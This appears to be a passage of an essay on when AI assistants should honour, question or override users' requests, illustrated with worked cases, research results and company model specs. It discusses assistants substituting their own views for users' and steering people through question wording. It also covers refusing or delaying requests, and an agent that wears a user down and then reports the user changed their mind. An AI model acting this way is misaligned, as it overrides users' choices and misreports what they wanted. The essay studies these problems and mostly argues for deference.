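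Wrongly overriding users may still be worse than wrongly obeying them in one respect, because an assistant that relies on its own judgment may push everyone in the same wrong direction. Except during a panic, users make many different mistakes, so the mistakes of an assistant that obeys them vary too.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish between a *delegate*, a representative who votes as the constituents would, and a *trustee*, who votes for what he or she thinks is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

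In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models act as both delegate and trustee for a hundred invented American voters. As a delegate, the model read a voter's biography and predicted their vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve that voter in the short and long term, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote. The researchers also asked each model for its own view, without mentioning any voter.

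On policies that divide experts, such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's own view. Agreement with that view rose from 57 to 72 per cent of votes with Claude Sonnet, for example, and from 63 to 83 per cent with GPT-4o. Averaged across the models, the shift varied widely between groups of voters.

| Invented voters | Delegate agrees with the model's own view | Long-term trustee agrees with it |
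|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On questions where experts largely agree, trustees usually moved towards the expert view. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off, because trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but more biased ones on open questions.

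However, the models' own views already matched the experts' on every settled question, so in both sets of policies the trustee may have been moving towards the model's own view. The experiment can't distinguish a trustee that reasons well about a voter's interests from one that substitutes its own opinion and is right whenever the experts are. Telling them apart would require questions that the model gets wrong and the experts get right.

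Language models also wrote the biographies, so no real people can say whether the trustee served them. The models are now old, and voting on immigration is not much like cancelling a flight. But the result is a reason to be cautious about having an assistant ask what would be good for Edith in the long run. The assistant may simply apply its general views about savings, and it would then interfere most with the people who least resemble its idea of a sensible person.

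Fulay and colleagues add that a general shift towards trustees could give the companies that make the models a lot of power over people's decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* raises a similar concern and favours AI that many people can understand and help shape over AI that a few control.

### The argument against deferring automatically

1. Some requests rest on a false belief or a moment of panic.
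2. Granting such a request can defeat something the person cares about more.
3. People use assistants to get what they care about.

So an assistant shouldn't grant every request automatically.

The first premise is hard to deny. If Ben thinks one flight in a thousand crashes, he is wrong. But an assistant's policy should depend on how common such requests are, and nobody has good figures on that.

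The second premise needs some evidence of what the person cares about more. If Ben has often said that he hates missing his sister's birthdays, and the drive would get him there a day late, then booking it defeats his aim. If the drive would get him there on time, booking it is consistent with that aim. If he is torn between a small extra danger and several hours of terror, he may not have decided which matters more to him, in which case the booking doesn't go against a settled preference.

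The third premise is true of most people most of the time, but some also want a tool that simply follows instructions. Edith may not want to explain her second lock to anybody, though she would presumably still want to be told if it were faulty.

Even if all three premises hold, they are reasons only against complying without comment. In many of these cases, the assistant can tell the person the missing fact and let them decide again. So someone can accept both arguments and conclude that the assistant should question some requests. But questioning has drawbacks too, and people don't always answer well.

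### How sure should an assistant be before it asks?

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a chance *p* that a request reflects a distorted preference. In this invented example, honouring the request gains 1 point if the preference is sound and loses 3 if it is distorted. Overriding the request loses 2 points if the preference is sound and gains 1 if it is distorted. Asking first loses 0.2 points for the delay, and the assistant then responds correctly 80 per cent of the time.

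If the preference is sound, the average score for asking is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) − 0.2 = 0.2. If it is distorted, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) − 0.2 = 0.

| Response | Sound preference | Distorted preference | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour | 1 | −3 | 1 − 4*p* |
| Ask | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 − 0.2*p* |
| Override | −2 | 1 | 3*p* − 2 |

Honouring is best when *p* is below about 0.21, asking is best between 0.21 and 0.69, and overriding is best above that. In the earlier example of a detector for distorted orders to sell shares, 80 of the 260 flagged orders were distorted, so *p* was 0.31 for a flagged order and the agent should ask. For an unflagged order, *p* was below 0.03, and the agent should sell without asking.

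The value of asking depends heavily on how often it leads to the right response. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, asking is best only between about 0.39 and 0.47. Below about 56 per cent, it is never best. An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" and gets a reflexive "yes" has probably learned very little.

The stakes matter as well. The next table keeps the 80 per cent figure and changes only the loss from honouring a distorted preference.

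| Loss from honouring a distorted preference | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (easy to undo) | 0.44 and 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.21 and 0.69 |
| 10 (hard to undo) | 0.09 and 0.48 |

An agent should usually make a booking without asking if it can easily cancel it later. If it can't reverse an action, it should ask first, even when it thinks the request is probably sound.

These scores leave out the wrong done by overriding someone, which may remain even if the person ends up better off. Suppose we subtract one point from both override scores, and assume that the user makes the final choice after being asked. Asking then scores higher than overriding at any *p* short of certainty. So even if they agree on every fact about Ben, people who think overriding is a serious wrong will almost never recommend it, while people who count only outcomes will do so fairly often.

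The example also treats being questioned as a small delay. Someone who has to justify every purchase may feel insulted, and may start lying to get past the questions. If each question subtracted a full point, asking would be best only between about 0.42 and 0.44.

The assistant can't observe these numbers directly in a conversation, so it has to estimate *p*. If it mistakes unusual preferences for distorted ones, its estimate will be too high for the people it understands least.

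### The rules on offer

OpenAI ranks instructions, with fixed "root" rules first, followed by the company's other rules, the instructions of the developer who built the product, and then the user's. Guidelines come last, and users can override them even by implication. The company says it puts as many of its rules as possible at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

Some protections rank above the user's wishes. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages behaviour likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI is more protective of teenagers and wants early intervention for them, with parents or other trusted adults involved. For agents, it recommends agreeing in advance on what the agent may do and preferring reversible actions. Its August 2026 revision added a section on being clear about the assistant's capabilities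 and limits, which matters for Ana because a chatbot with only her description can't examine her mole.

Two details of the ranking serve frightened users poorly. When two messages from the same user conflict, the later one normally takes precedence, so Ana's plea at midnight would cancel her instruction from Sunday. (OpenAI tells the model to assume that earlier context still matters when it is unclear whether the subject has changed, but "Forget what I said" is clear.) And when two root-level rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default. That is usually cautious, but while prices are falling it leaves Chen's savings in the market.

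Anthropic relies more on weighing considerations than on ranking them. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy, and generally to err towards autonomy. They accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. By this test, Claude would have some reason to answer Femi, who approves of her nightly question, and to hold back with Ana, who wishes she could stop. Users can't easily predict the result, though, because it depends on what Claude thinks they would endorse.

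Stanford's course on preference learning gives a list of conditions. By default, a system should respect people's preferences, especially about their own lives. It may override them in three situations:

- They seriously harm other people.
- People formed them under poor conditions, such as fatigue or manipulation.
- Many individually reasonable choices add up to a collective harm.

A system that overrides a request should explain what it has done, document the harm that justified it, and let the person appeal. In the course's example of peer review, an assistant could help a harsh reviewer be consistently harsh, or nudge the reviewer towards constructive criticism because harshness hurts authors.

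The requirement to allow appeals is good, and most chatbots have nothing like it. But the second condition is too broad. Taken literally, it would permit an assistant to override Dina, who has probably slept badly for weeks and formed her preference because of a threat. Such circumstances matter if they have distorted what someone wants, but an assistant can't infer that from the circumstances alone.

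*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests starting from the assistant's role. A tool with a narrow job should follow the norms for that job, and a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate these norms. The assistant then doesn't have to decide which of Ben's moods reflects what he really wants, because satisfying his preferences is no longer the standard.

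Finance already has role norms of this kind. A broker who only executes orders will normally sell when the client says so, while an adviser is supposed to consider whether a sale suits the client. Chen could reasonably expect either, as long as he knew which he had hired. But a general assistant may act as his broker, his adviser and something like a friend on the same day, and there are no agreed norms yet for an assistant that combines all three roles.

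These approaches agree about many requests, but they come apart over Ana's midnight plea.

| Approach | What it implies when Ana cancels Sunday's instruction at midnight |
|---|---|
| The later instruction wins, as for OpenAI | Answer her |
| Reliance must be endorsed on reflection, as for Askell and Carlsmith | Probably hold back, because she has said she wants to stop |
| Poor conditions can justify overriding, as for Stanford | The assistant may hold back if it explains why and lets her appeal |
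| The role sets the norm, as in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* | It depends on what people would agree that a good assistant does |

### How often assistants question people

A model may not follow its written rules. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on six behaviours that support users' control over their own lives. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another scored the 20 models' replies by deducting points for specific faults. Four of the behaviours are relevant here.

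| Behaviour | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Asks about essential information that is missing | 12.8 |
| Corrects a false statement in the user's message | 30.7 |
| Leaves an important decision with the user | 38.7 |
| Accepts an unusual value instead of steering the user away from it | 41.6 |

Twelve of the 20 models scored under 10 for asking questions. When a message contained a false statement, the typical reply neither repeated nor mentioned it. An assistant that replied this way would book Ben's drive without correcting his belief about crashes.

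In the tests on important decisions, the imaginary user asked the model to make a decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, and gave a reason for wanting the model to decide, such as stress. The typical model hesitated but then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored 60.7 on average and OpenAI's scored 21.2.

The ranking changed when users had odd values, such as caring more about palindromic numbers than about money. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 23.3, and Meta's highest, at 56.2. So the models that were best at returning decisions to users were also the most likely to argue with an unconventional value. Such an assistant might ask Edith a lot of questions, mostly about the wrong things.

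These scores are an imperfect measure of good behaviour. An AI system that hands the question back to a stressed user begging for a decision hasn't honoured the request. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may also prefer a good guess to a question. When 468 people rated some of the replies, they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while the scoring model's agreement with the average person was 0.58.

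The tests used only single messages. OpenAI has since retired some of the models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and newer models may ask more or better questions.

### When a question steers

The wording of a question can push someone towards one answer. Before placing Chen's order, the agent could ask "Do you really want to lock in your losses?" or "Do you want to protect what is left?" The first would push him towards keeping his shares, and the second towards selling them. Even if he understood all the relevant facts, his answer could depend on which question the agent asked.

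OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as a balance between not steering users with an agenda and clarifying their assumptions or criticising their plans when appropriate. An agenda may show only in which requests the assistant questions. If an assistant questions every panicky sale of shares but never a reckless purchase in a boom, it is promoting holding shares, even if each question is fair. A company that earns fees on invested savings would have a motive to build such an assistant.

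Repeatedly asking people to confirm a choice can also pressure them. Someone who has to confirm five times may give up because they are tired, and the agent could then report that the user changed their mind.

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, try to measure this sort of pressure. They score a possible reply as follows:

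autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Their test conversations cover failures such as feeding a user's dependence on reassurance, intervening too much, and using fear or guilt to push people towards safety. An AI would be doing the last of these if it told Ben, "Imagine your sister getting the call after you crash", which might get him onto the plane, but only by frightening him about something else.

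The system writes several replies and picks the one with the highest score. Its average score was 0.41, compared with 0.16 for a basic version of the same small model. The same scoring models chose and graded the replies, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A single human judge compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14, which is weak evidence. The heavy penalty for coercion is also a value judgment, and someone who cared more about safety might choose a smaller one.

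A developer can check for steering by reversing the case. If Ben had asked for the flight, would the assistant have asked him to consider driving? It needn't if the figures support flying, but it should be able to give that reason openly. The assistant should also be willing to act on whichever option Ben chooses. If it will act on only one, it has already decided and should tell him so.

### The four cases

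The most important considerations are the evidence of distortion, the stakes on both sides, whether the action is reversible, harm to other people, and any earlier instructions. These considerations lead to different responses in the four cases.

| Case | If the assistant wrongly does as asked | If it wrongly refuses | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina's move | Little harm, unless her story is false | He may find her | Honour at once |
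| Ben's drive | A slightly more dangerous trip | He travels in terror or stays at home | Question once, then honour |
| Ana's mole | The habit gets stronger | A bad night, or a missed warning if the mole has changed | Honour at first, question later |
| Chen's sale | He misses a recovery | He loses money he may need soon | Question quickly, then honour |

Dina's assistant has no evidence of distortion, and refusing her could be disastrous. It should start helping in its first reply, without asking her to prove she is in danger. It can ask useful questions about the plan, such as whether her former partner can see her phone or bank statements. If they have children together, it should mention that moving away could breach a custody order and that a domestic violence service or a lawyer can advise her. She could be lying to escape a debt, but helping a debtor move does much less harm than leaving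 a threatened woman where she is. A request to find out where someone else has moved would be very different, because the danger would then be to that person.

Ben's agent should mention the train, give him the accident figures and ask whether they change his mind. The stakes are lower than the comparison with flying suggests. At recent American rates, a 1,000-kilometre drive involves well under one chance in 10,000 of a death, so if he still wants to drive, the agent should book it without further argument. It should be firmer if he plans to drive all night without sleep, because that would endanger other people. It can decline to plan that route and offer the same journey with a hotel stop. This overrides his request, but Mill's principle allows it because it protects others.

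The assistant should give Ana a plain answer the first time she asks. If nothing has changed by the twentieth night, her wish to stop asking is a good reason not to keep repeating it. If she agreed on Sunday to wait until morning, the assistant should hold her to that unless she has new medical facts. If she made no such agreement, it shouldn't impose one at midnight. If she insists, it can repeat the doctor's findings once and offer to help her plan during the day for the next night.

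People who accept everything so far could still disagree about Chen. Someone who gives great weight to autonomy would have the agent sell immediately, because it is his money and he has said what he wants, while someone who gives more weight to his long-term welfare might have it wait until the next day. But waiting is a bet on share prices, and the agent has no particular reason to think it would win. If Chen had asked for a day's delay in a calmer year, or had chosen a mode trained for long-term well-being that delays such sales, he would have chosen to take that bet himself. Otherwise, the agent should ask one short question, such as when he will need the money, and tell him he could also sell only part of his holdings.

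The agent should also tell him what will happen if he doesn't reply. It could say that it will sell everything in ten minutes unless he cancels. Otherwise, if he has gone to lie down and never sees the question, the agent will in effect have refused his last instruction, which was to sell.

The agent should be much slower to act if Chen also tells it to send the proceeds to a new "safe account" after a phone call from someone claiming to be from his bank. He would lose almost nothing by leaving the cash in his own account for an hour, but he may never recover money sent to a thief. The agent can sell the shares straight away and hold the transfer until Chen has called the bank on a number he already had.
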